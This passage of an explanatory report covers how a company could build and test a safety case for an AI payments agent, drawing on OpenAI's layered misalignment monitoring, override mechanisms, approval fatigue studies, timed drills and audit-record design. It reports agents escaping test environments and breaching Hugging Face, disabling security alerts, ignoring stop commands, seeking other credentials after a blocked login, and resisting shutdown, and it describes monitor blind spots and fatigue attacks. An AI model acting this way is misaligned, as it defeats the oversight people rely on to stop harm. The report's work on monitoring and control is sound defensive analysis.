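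The bound accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of faults. Suppose the 300 faults are 100 forged invoices, 100 misread digits and 100 confusions between suppliers with similar names, and all 15 misses are in the last group. The miss rate for confused suppliers is then 15%, with an upper bound of about 22%. If most of the agent's real errors are of this kind, nearly two wrong payments a month will get through. The company should report the results for each kind of fault and explain why its mix of test faults resembles the faults it expects.

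Faults that people happen to notice are a weaker substitute. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's March monitor caught every interaction that employees had independently reported, and others. If there were ten such reports, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 26%, and if there were 100, it would be about 3%. Even 100 reports would probably overstate the monitor's ability, because employees report behaviour they can see, which is likely to be easier for a monitor to catch too.

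### Checking the payments nobody flagged

Seeded faults measure how well the monitor catches the errors that testers thought of. Finding out how well it catches other errors requires someone to examine activity that the monitor passed as normal.

Suppose the agent completes 10,000 runs in a month. The monitor flags 200 of them, and staff find a real fault in 40. Reviewing only flagged runs can't reveal the faults the monitor missed, so the company also checks a random 5% of the other 9,800 runs, or 490, against the invoice, the purchase order and the bank's data. It finds one more fault. Since it checked one run in 20, that fault implies about 20 among all the unflagged runs. The estimated total is 60 faults, of which the monitor caught 40, for a detection rate of about 67%.

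An estimate that rests on a single discovery is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 1 to about 110 missed faults, which corresponds to a detection rate between about 98% and 27%. If the sample had contained no faults, the company could have reported a perfect month, though up to 58 missed faults would still have been consistent with the result at the 95% level.

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but takes more staff time. If the company checked 20% of the unflagged runs and found four faults, it would again estimate 20 misses, but the interval for the detection rate would narrow to roughly 45% to 85%. At ten minutes a check, the 5% sample takes about 80 hours a month and the 20% sample takes more than 320, which is about the working time of two people.

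The company can use the hours better by checking a larger share of the riskier payments. It could check half of the payments to recently changed accounts and 2% of the others, then estimate the total faults by multiplying the number found in the first group by 2 and in the second by 50. It can also wait for complaints. Most suppliers who don't receive their money will complain within a month or two, so complaints eventually give a fairly good count of payments that went to a wrong account. Complaints are less useful for counting double payments, since a supplier who has been paid too much has less reason to write.

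### False alarms and the cost of monitoring

Wrong payments are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 payments go to a wrong account and the monitor catches 95% of them, it raises nine or ten true alerts. If it also flags 2% of the correct payments, it raises about 200 false alerts, so only about one alert in 22 is real.

Staff could probably handle this, which is about ten alerts per working day. If the monitor flagged 10% of correct payments, there would be nearly 50 alerts a day, and fewer than one in 100 would be real. A person who has cleared 100 harmless alerts is likely to look less carefully at the next. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore improve the detection rate but result in fewer wrong payments being cancelled, because staff would miss more of the real alerts.

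A threshold that raises fewer false alarms often raises fewer true ones, so a reviewer should see the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from the same version of the monitor, at the same setting. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-horizon model deliberately conservative, and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often. It says this did not weaken them, but it gave neither rate from before or after the change. The payments company would have to repeat its 300 tests after such a change.

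Monitoring also takes computing power, since a second AI model that reads every trace may have to process as much text as the agent did. The company can reduce this load by running simple rules first and sending only doubtful cases to the model, but then any fault the rules miss will never reach the model, which is better at finding faults. Full traces also create a privacy risk because they contain invoices and bank details, which each additional reader could leak.

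### How long noticing takes

The claim about the payments monitor includes a 20-minute deadline, so any later alert counts as a miss. If six of the 285 alerts had come after the deadline, the detection rate for this claim would be 279 out of 300, or 93%. The average alert time can hide such delays, because a monitor could take two minutes on most days and an hour when the system is busy, and still have a good average.

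The point at which the clock starts also matters. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts runs from the detection of a concerning activity, so the company could meet it even if an agent had worked for hours before anything detected a problem. The March system reviewed a session only after it had ended, within 30 minutes according to Blockchain News, so a harmful action in the first minute of a five-hour session might have gone unreviewed for about five and a half hours. The payments company has to start its clock at the agent's instruction, because the hold starts then too.

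Some delays have been far longer than any of these targets. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that OpenAI discovered one incident of 18 July 2026 on 9 August, and one of 15 May ten days after it happened. Such late discoveries can help correct a model, but they come too late to stop a payment. The company may also count few misses in a month, then find more after staff have had another month to look.

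### Known blind spots

A company should list the faults that its monitor is unlikely to detect and name another control for each. The payments company's list would include false entries in the supplier register, payments through uninstrumented tools, and monitor outages. The payment service could stop releasing payments during an outage. To catch false register entries, the company could phone the supplier, on a number it already holds, whenever an account changes.

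Alerts must also travel by a route that the agent can't alter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts. The payments company can guard against this by denying the agent access to the alert system and by sending a test alert every few minutes. If a test alert fails to arrive, staff know they can no longer take a lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

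Rare faults are hard to rule out by observation. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the company needs about 30,000 runs without it. That would take three months, and the company must be able to recognise the fault. OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may require prolonged observation, that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its own researchers' use may not carry over to other settings. It adds that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Having few incidents under strong safeguards is therefore not good evidence that the company could safely remove those safeguards.

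Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on how informative that reasoning is. The Stack quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI calling GPT-6 "an important decrease in monitorability".

### OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. The company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The breach followed in July, more than 30 hours after the models' first escape. According to IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI allegedly needed a week to work out that its own agent was responsible. The July failure was only partly a failure to detect, since at least one alert did not lead to an adequate response.

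OpenAI regards monitoring as one of three safeguards for its more capable models, alongside alignment and security measures, and it greatly expanded the monitoring after the breach. It described the result on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* gives a detailed account of the four layers:

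- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms.
- Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for signs such as deception or unauthorised actions.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent. It reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
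- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the agent's conversation with network logs, other system data and information from past incidents before alerting a person.

The order saves money because the cheap probes screen a great deal of activity and the expensive investigators examine only what the earlier layers pass on. It also means that only the last layer checks the agent's transcript against outside evidence. If the AI reviewer finds nothing wrong with a misleading transcript, the network logs that would contradict it may never be examined.

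To catch what the Layer 0 probes miss, OpenAI sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. A sample of this size is good at finding repeated faults. If the probes miss the same behaviour in 59 separate cases, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 5% for a single case. Because an AI reviewer judges the sample, any estimate based on it will leave out faults that both the probes and the reviewer overlook.

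Traffic from frontier reinforcement learning runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. The 5% sample provides no check on this traffic. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and uses red teams, and these could reveal what the reviewer misses.

Coverage is now much wider than it was in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, and all internal Codex traffic. It also covers most workloads for models that OpenAI judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model. After July, a reviewer would want to know which of those workloads are not covered.

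OpenAI's monitoring would be too slow for the payments company. For reinforcement learning and Codex, the AI reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. When paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. An action just after a 30-minute check could therefore take 45 minutes to reach a person, not counting the investigation, and the payments company has allowed 20. The delay is reasonable for OpenAI, because training would slow down if it had to wait for every investigation. The payments company can also let its agent continue during an investigation, but only because the payment service holds the money in the meantime.

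### What the replays can establish

The best-known evidence for OpenAI's system is its replay of the July incident. According to the Tribune, the company believes that the alert, which came about 30 minutes after the first escape in the replay, would have given responders time to interrupt the activity "well before" the models reached external services. The replay shows that the new system can recognise this kind of behaviour in a recording, and that the behaviour was visible early enough to matter. This is a real improvement, since no misalignment monitors were running at the time of the incident.

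The replay also covers only a single incident. With one fault and no misses, the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the miss rate, and a monitor that misses 19 out of 20 such incidents would still have one chance in 20 of passing. Even this bound is generous, because the formula assumes the case was picked at random, whereas OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident and then tested it on the same one. Diario TI points out that the company made the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

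The replay also could not test how staff would respond to an alert, because a recording doesn't change when somebody raises one. The claim that staff would have intervened in time is therefore a judgement about how they would have behaved. The neglected warning of 27 June is a reason to doubt that claim, although OpenAI has since reorganised how it handles alerts. A drill with staff who don't know that it is a drill would be better evidence than the replay.

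The September escape, which the monitoring flagged live within 15 minutes, is stronger evidence that the system can work. But it can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because OpenAI learned of the escape from the monitor itself. If the monitor had missed a second escape that week, the public record might look the same.

To test its long-horizon monitor, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved, and let the model act in them again under the new safeguards. This test, published in July, is closer to real use than replaying a recording because the model can react to the monitor. But OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same misconduct each time, partly by chance and partly because the environments are imperfect copies. A run without an alert may therefore mean that the monitor missed misconduct or that none occurred.

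The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out and did no harm. Safety engineers usually rate a failure by the harm it could credibly have caused, and by that standard this miss might not be minor. If the payments monitor missed a 4,000-euro payment to a fraudster and the bank happened to reject it, the company should still count it as a 4,000-euro miss.

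OpenAI restored limited access to the model after these tests and reported on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. This gives some reassurance about the sessions that the monitor covered. In the same month, models were breaking into Hugging Face during an evaluation that had no misalignment monitors.

A customer such as the payments company gets only part of this system. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for selected external deployments, where it does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. These alerts could add to the payments company's monitoring, but only if someone there receives them and knows what to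 do. OpenAI's monitor also has no access to the company's supplier register, so the company can't expect it to notice a well-formed payment going to the wrong account.

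## Override and the evidence that the agent can be stopped in time

If the payments monitor raises an alert 20 minutes after a wrong instruction, the company has 40 minutes left before the money is sent. The tree allows 30 of those minutes for a person to order a cancellation and another 5 for the payment service to carry it out. Whether the payment is cancelled in time depends on what the order actually halts, and on whether the person who gets the alert is at a desk, paying attention and authorised to act.

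### What each form of override halts

An override can apply to a single action, the agent, or the systems the agent uses. An agent may start sub-agents to do part of its work, and these don't necessarily stop when it does.

| Form of override | What it halts | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One action, until a person agrees to it | Every action that needs no approval |
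| Approval on escalation | Actions that a rule or monitor refers to a person | Everything the rule or monitor lets through |
| Pause | The agent's next step, while its working state survives | Payments in the hold, scheduled jobs, sub-agents with their own processes |
| Stop | The agent's process, often with the loss of its working state | The same, with any half-finished transaction left as it was |
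| Withdrawal of credentials or network access | New requests to the systems concerned | Requests those systems have already accepted, logins that haven't expired, and the agent itself |
| Takeover | The agent's control of the task | Whatever the agent had already set going, which the person inherits |

No form of override recalls a message that the agent has already sent.

Suppose staff discover at 11:00 that the agent has been misreading a new invoice layout since 10:15. They press stop, and the agent's process ends. But the payments in the hold keep going to the bank, and the first misread one will leave at 11:15. A sub-agent that sorts the morning's invoices is still working under its own login. Several suppliers have been emailed to expect the money.

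An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine calls a kill switch necessary but not sufficient, and recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions. At the payments company, staff should deal with the queue first by freezing all releases at the payment service, then withdraw the logins of the agent and its sub-agents, and finally end their processes. New instructions from the agent are less urgent because the hold would delay each one by an hour.

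Approval on escalation can be no more reliable than the mechanism that decides when to escalate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI classifier reviews risky actions in the user's place and allows or blocks each one. When it blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to a person. If it has no way to ask a person, it ends the process.

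The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If an agent attempted only such actions, and the classifier independently had a 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through before three blocks in a row stopped the agent would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The limit of three is useful against an agent that keeps trying, but a single dangerous action may be enough to cause harm.

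Sub-agents need their own check because the main agent's orders look to them like orders from the user, so nearly any task seems authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore examines a task when the main agent hands it over, and examines the sub-agent's history when the results come back. The payments company can solve the problem more easily by having the payment service apply the 5,000-euro limit to every login, whichever agent uses it.

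### Stopping and undoing

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to stop its own test agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access and, in 10 of 122 runs, took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. On 28 July, a security monitor flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

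An hour is a quick response for a team that first had to work out what was happening, but the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI attributes the delay to its monitoring, which covered general traffic and had no component for monitoring the evaluation in real time.

The stop also didn't remove what the agents had left behind. One agent had posted messages on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents in the evaluation found and used them, so ending the first agent's run would not have ended its influence. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what remained. The most serious attempt, to insert malicious code into a public software project, failed because a human maintainer refused the code, not because the agent was stopped.

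After the hold ends, the payments company can only ask the recipient to return the money, which an honest supplier will probably do and a fraudster won't. Even when the company cancels a payment, effects of the agent's other actions can remain. If the agent saved the wrong account number in its notes, it may repeat the error on the next invoice. The email promising payment also needs a correction. The safety case therefore needs one claim about stopping the agent and another about correcting what it has already done, each with its own tests.

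*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured unsafe continuation and recovery separately in simulated trials of agents that control robots. When conditions changed mid-task, agents without a separate control layer always carried on unsafely, and 22.2% still did with the layer. The system recovered successfully in 90.7% of cases. Real robots could do better or worse, but a company that reported only the recovery figure would hide the more worrying rate of unsafe continuation.

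A sudden stop can do damage. Suppose the agent marks an invoice as paid in the accounts and then instructs the payment service. If the stop falls between those steps, the accounts show a payment that the supplier never received. If the agent pays first and is stopped before it updates the accounts, it may pay the invoice again when it restarts. The payment service can prevent the double payment by refusing a second instruction with the same invoice number. To find the missing payment, someone has to compare the accounts with the payment service's records after every stop.

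Stopping a machine can be physically dangerous, since a robot that loses power may drop what it is holding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from computing, in which an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran. A person who shut down the same machines to stop an agent would have destroyed the same work.

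### Why the stop acts outside the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported losing control of OpenClaw, an AI agent she had connected to her inbox and told to ask for approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses an agent's working text to make room for more. The agent then kept running despite repeated commands to stop, and she had to end it on the Mac mini that hosted it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but *Incident 1542* reports only that it tried to delete emails.

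The request for approval and the commands to stop were both text that the agent had to read and follow. The software lost the request, and the agent didn't act on the commands. Ending the process worked because it didn't require the agent to do anything.

Withdrawing a login is also an outside control, but it may not be enough on its own. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent met a login error and began searching files and settings for other credentials. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that agents are designed to try another path after a refusal. If the payments company withdraws the agent's login to the payment service, it should also end the agent's process and make sure that no other login within the agent's reach can release money. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

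Qin and colleagues also give an engineering reason for the separation. If the rules for stopping sit in their own layer, engineers can test and change them without touching the agent. When the payments company adopts a new model, it will have to retest the stop but won't have to rebuild it.

The drawback of an outside stop is that it can interrupt the agent partway through a step. The company could first tell the agent to finish or abandon its current step, then cut it off from outside if it hasn't done so within 30 seconds. That would usually leave less to tidy up. But the safety case can rely only on the cut-off, since the claim in the tree has to hold whatever the agent does.

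### How attentively people approve

Requiring approval before an action is, in principle, the strictest form of override. Its value depends on how often people refuse bad actions. Most measurements of this come from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens of approval requests a day.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them do a coding session in which one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

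Anthropic has an interest in this result, because the post also announces that auto mode will replace most approvals by default and reports that auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to protect, and a finance clerk may well be more careful with an employer's money. But a clerk who refused dangerous requests five times as often as these testers would still approve about a third of them.

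Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

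Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, but users also see plans less often than commands and can understand them more easily.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem to take more care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

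Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Even so, a reviewer should hesitate to accept a clerk's fraud awareness certificate as evidence that the clerk will check each payment.

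Attention may also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. From the earlier to the later part of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

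Either habit or better code could explain this, and Yu and colleagues could not measure code quality directly. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The longer wait is worrying for an override with a deadline, whatever the cause.

As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions beforehand to interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

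Relying on interruption can be sensible for code, which a developer can usually restore, but an interruption comes too late for an action that takes effect at once. A high interruption rate mostly shows that people keep the agent on task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

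### Authority, cover and what the screen shows

The person who receives the alert must be able to cancel a payment without asking anyone. If a clerk has to find a manager first, the time it takes to stop the payment depends on when the manager is available. The company could require two signatures to release a flagged payment and only one to hold it. It should also not blame staff for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, or they will wait until they are certain before stopping a payment.

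Someone has to be on duty whenever a payment is in the hold. If the agent sends its last instruction at 17:30, that payment leaves at 18:30. A finance team that goes home at 17:30 can't cancel the last 60 payments of the day. One person isn't enough cover even during office hours, because that person will sometimes be at lunch or in a meeting.

An approval request has to show the user what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

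The prompt "Pay invoice 4471?" has the same defect. The approver needs to see the proposed account next to the registered one, when either last changed, and how many minutes remain. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that software vendors should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

A screen that adds "Recommended: approve" encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing other evidence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) avoids this in its experiment by describing each action without recommending a decision. The payments company could do the same.

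Too many alerts can keep people from stopping an agent in time. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how such a load could affect safety. In one version, tested on 125 deliberately difficult actions, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of the actions, even though it then allowed some dangerous ones without review.

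An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system refers 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 of them produce 44 reviews. By the time the malicious action arrives, the reviewer's reliability has fallen to about 60%, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the system refers only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh. A fraudster could do the same to the payments company by sending dozens of odd but harmless invoices before the forged one.

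Turan's results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agent actions. The refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell as requests accumulated, which suggests that such a curve exists. But their rate started at 17%, far below that of the perfect reviewer in the simulation.

### Timed drills

The company has to run drills to find out whether its staff will act in time, because it can't learn this from a written procedure. In each drill, a tester seeds a fault, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account that the company secretly controls, and the alert reaches staff in the usual way. The clock starts at the alert and stops when the payment service confirms the cancellation. The tester then checks with the bank that no money left. The drill succeeds if the confirmation comes before the hold on the payment expires.

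Suppose 54 of 60 drills succeed. The observed failure rate is 10%, and the 95% upper bound, calculated as for the monitor, is about 19%. The tree requires about 96% of alerts on wrong payments to end in a timely cancellation (0.97 × 0.99). If the true failure rate were 4%, six or more failures in 60 drills would occur only about 3% of the time, so the company should assume that the claim is false. Even 60 successes out of 60 would not have been enough to demonstrate the claim, because that would take 74 drills without a failure.

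The causes of the six failures are more useful than the rate. Perhaps three alerts came while the only authorised person was at lunch, two clerks waited for a manager's consent, and once the payment service acknowledged the order to stop but didn't carry it out in time. The company can add a deputy, change the consent rule and repair the software. It then needs new drills, because the old ones tested a procedure it no longer uses.

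Some drills must be unannounced. Suppose the company announced 30 of its 60 drills, and five of the six failures were among the other 30. The failure rate for unannounced drills would then be about 17%, with an upper bound of about 32%. Unannounced drills are the better guide to a real alert because fraud also comes without warning. Anthropic's experiment was similar in that the testers knew someone was evaluating them but didn't know which behaviour mattered.

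Staff should know that unannounced drills take place, even if they don't know when. Someone outside the exercise also has to be ready to end it if a real fault occurs during the drill.

The company should also test under load, such as when three alerts arrive together at the end of the month, and during outages. A login system failure could lock staff out of the payment service while it keeps releasing money, and the messaging system that carries the alerts may fail too. For each outage, the company has to decide whether the payment service should hold or release payments, then cause the outage on purpose to check that the service does so. It can also replace the agent with a simple program that ignores every message and keeps sending payment instructions after the stop.

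Each drill should end with a search for leftover activity, because a screen that shows the agent's process as ended is no evidence about its sub-agents, scheduled jobs, unsent emails or payments on hold. If a login stays valid for eight hours, the company should watch the payment service and the network for at least that long, since five minutes without activity prove little. AISI reviewed its full set of runs over the following hours and days, using automated searches and expert reading.

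### When nobody is sure

Staff will sometimes reach the deadline without knowing whether an alert is real, so the company has to choose a default in advance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) makes pausing the default when teams can't rule out a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes.

However, the activity continues during those 30 minutes until a person stops it, so under the published rule it would keep running if nobody answered the alert. OpenAI gives no drill results and no figures on how often its teams have met the limit.

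At the payments company, the default is to continue, so a flagged payment goes out when the hold ends if staff haven't made a decision. If staff are late with 10% of their decisions, as in the drills, about one flagged wrong payment a month will go out, at a cost of up to 5,000 euros. Holding flagged payments until someone clears them would prevent that loss, but late decisions would then delay about 20 of the 200 correct payments that the monitor flags each month.

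About one alert in 22 is real, so the hold delays about 21 correct payments for each wrong one it catches. If the wrong payment was for 5,000 euros, the hold saves the company money as long as the average delay costs less than about 240 euros. A delay of an hour or two will usually cost less than that, but a weekend's delay may cost more if a small supplier needs the money to pay wages.

Stopping the whole agent at every alert would lose far more working time. With about ten alerts a day and up to 30 minutes for each decision, the agent could be idle for five hours of an eight-hour day. Staff would probably start clearing alerts without reading them. Anthropic faced the same problem with auto mode, which wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If every wrong block ended the session, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of ending unnecessarily. Auto mode therefore blocks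 only the one action and lets the agent continue.

Letting the agent continue is harder to defend where nothing like the payment hold exists. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. In such a case the harm can grow while people deliberate, so an automatic stop should come before the investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that safeguards must operate as fast as the agents do. Where stopping is dangerous too, as with a robot carrying a load, the default has to be a safe sequence, such as lowering the load before cutting the power, and the drills have to cover every step.

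## Audit records and the evidence of what happened

Suppose a supplier writes in March that it never received 7,200 euros for an invoice from January. The hold ended weeks ago, so nobody can cancel the payment. The finance team wants to know where the money went, whether the payment followed the company's rules and who approved it, and the audit record may be its only evidence. The safety case includes the claims that this record contains each instruction, alert, decision and cancellation with its time, and that an examiner can detect any later change. Both claims need evidence, but the second is easier to support because the company can buy storage that makes changes detectable, while it has to work out for itself what the record should contain.

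### What an investigator has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an investigator has to reach. It identifies an action, the circumstances, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so they arrive at five dimensions of auditability:

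| Dimension | What the investigator asks | How the payments record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | An entry shows a call to the payment service but not the account number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Two refused attempts before the successful one are missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | The approver's name is missing |
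| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused it? | An entry names the sub-agent that sent the instruction, but not the agent or person that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator could edit entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues define two measures for each dimension, because a single number can be misleading. For actions, they measure what share appears in the record and what share of the necessary fields those entries contain. If the payments record had an entry for every payment but kept only two of eight necessary fields, it would score 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

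Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook because a record of the final action can look complete without it. In one of their examples, an agent looks up customer data and sends an email. The record shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent revised it, and a person approved the second version. An investigator couldn't tell this email from one that went through on the first attempt.

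A gap in the record is also ambiguous, since a missing approval could mean nobody approved the payment or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem but suggest marking the start and end of each phase. The payment service could write "no approval required" for every payment below the limit. A payment with no approval entry of any kind would then always indicate a fault.

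A system counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on each of seven of the framework's ten measures. The other three, such as the time needed to verify the record's integrity, only describe the quality and cost of an audit. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so the company can't use the framework to determine how good its record has to be. They also argue only informally that five dimensions are enough.

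### The missing approver

The January payment was above the 5,000-euro limit, so a member of the finance staff had to approve it. Suppose the company also forbids people from approving payments for their own orders. The payment record contains the amount, the supplier, the account, the time, the name of the person who ordered the goods (Khan) and the words "approved: yes", but not the approver's name.

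The payment complied with the rule if a colleague approved it, but not if Khan did. The audit entries would be the same either way, so an investigator couldn't determine who approved it, even if the company also recorded every model input and output and every network request.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. For each rule, an investigator needs a set of fields to decide whether it was followed. If one of those fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the outcome is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". The proof is simply that a decision requires all the fields. They say the result is not deep.

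It is also slightly too strict when applied to single payments. An investigator can clear a 3,200-euro payment without a name, because it needed no approval. If the entry for the 7,200-euro payment read "approved: no", the payment would be a violation no matter who had refused it. The investigator needs the name only for large, approved payments, but those are the payments the rule is about.

An average can hide such a gap. If two of the company's 20 rules depend on the approver's name, investigators can still check 90% of the rules, but the two they can't check may protect most of the money.

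The company can avoid the problem by writing down its rules first and listing the fields each one needs. For the decision to allow an action, Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording the outcome, the relevant inputs, any required human approval and the policy version. The version is easy to forget, but this company has already lowered its approval limit once, so an investigator can't judge an old payment without knowing which limit applied that day.

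The missing name may be in another system's records, such as the login records of the approval screen. If no system recorded it, later analysis can't recover it. The method also works only for rules that a machine could check. A machine couldn't check "Pay only genuine invoices", for example. Even with a complete record, someone would still have to judge whether the invoice was genuine.

### How an examiner can detect a change

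In an ordinary database, an administrator can change an account number without leaving a trace. Nian and colleagues put such a record at level 0 of their integrity scale. Level 1 is append-only storage, which allows new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be deleted or reordered. This stops accidents and casual tampering. But the protection depends on the storage system's settings, and an examiner who receives a copy of the entries can't tell whether someone temporarily turned it off.

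Level 2 is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, its hash, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. Here are three payments with invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone alters payment 2 |
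|---|---|---|
| Payment 1: 3,200 euros to account 0718 | 9c4e | 9c4e |
| Payment 2: 4,100 euros to account 5526, altered to 5562 | 51ab | e07d |
| Payment 3: 1,950 euros to account 3391 | b83f | 264c |

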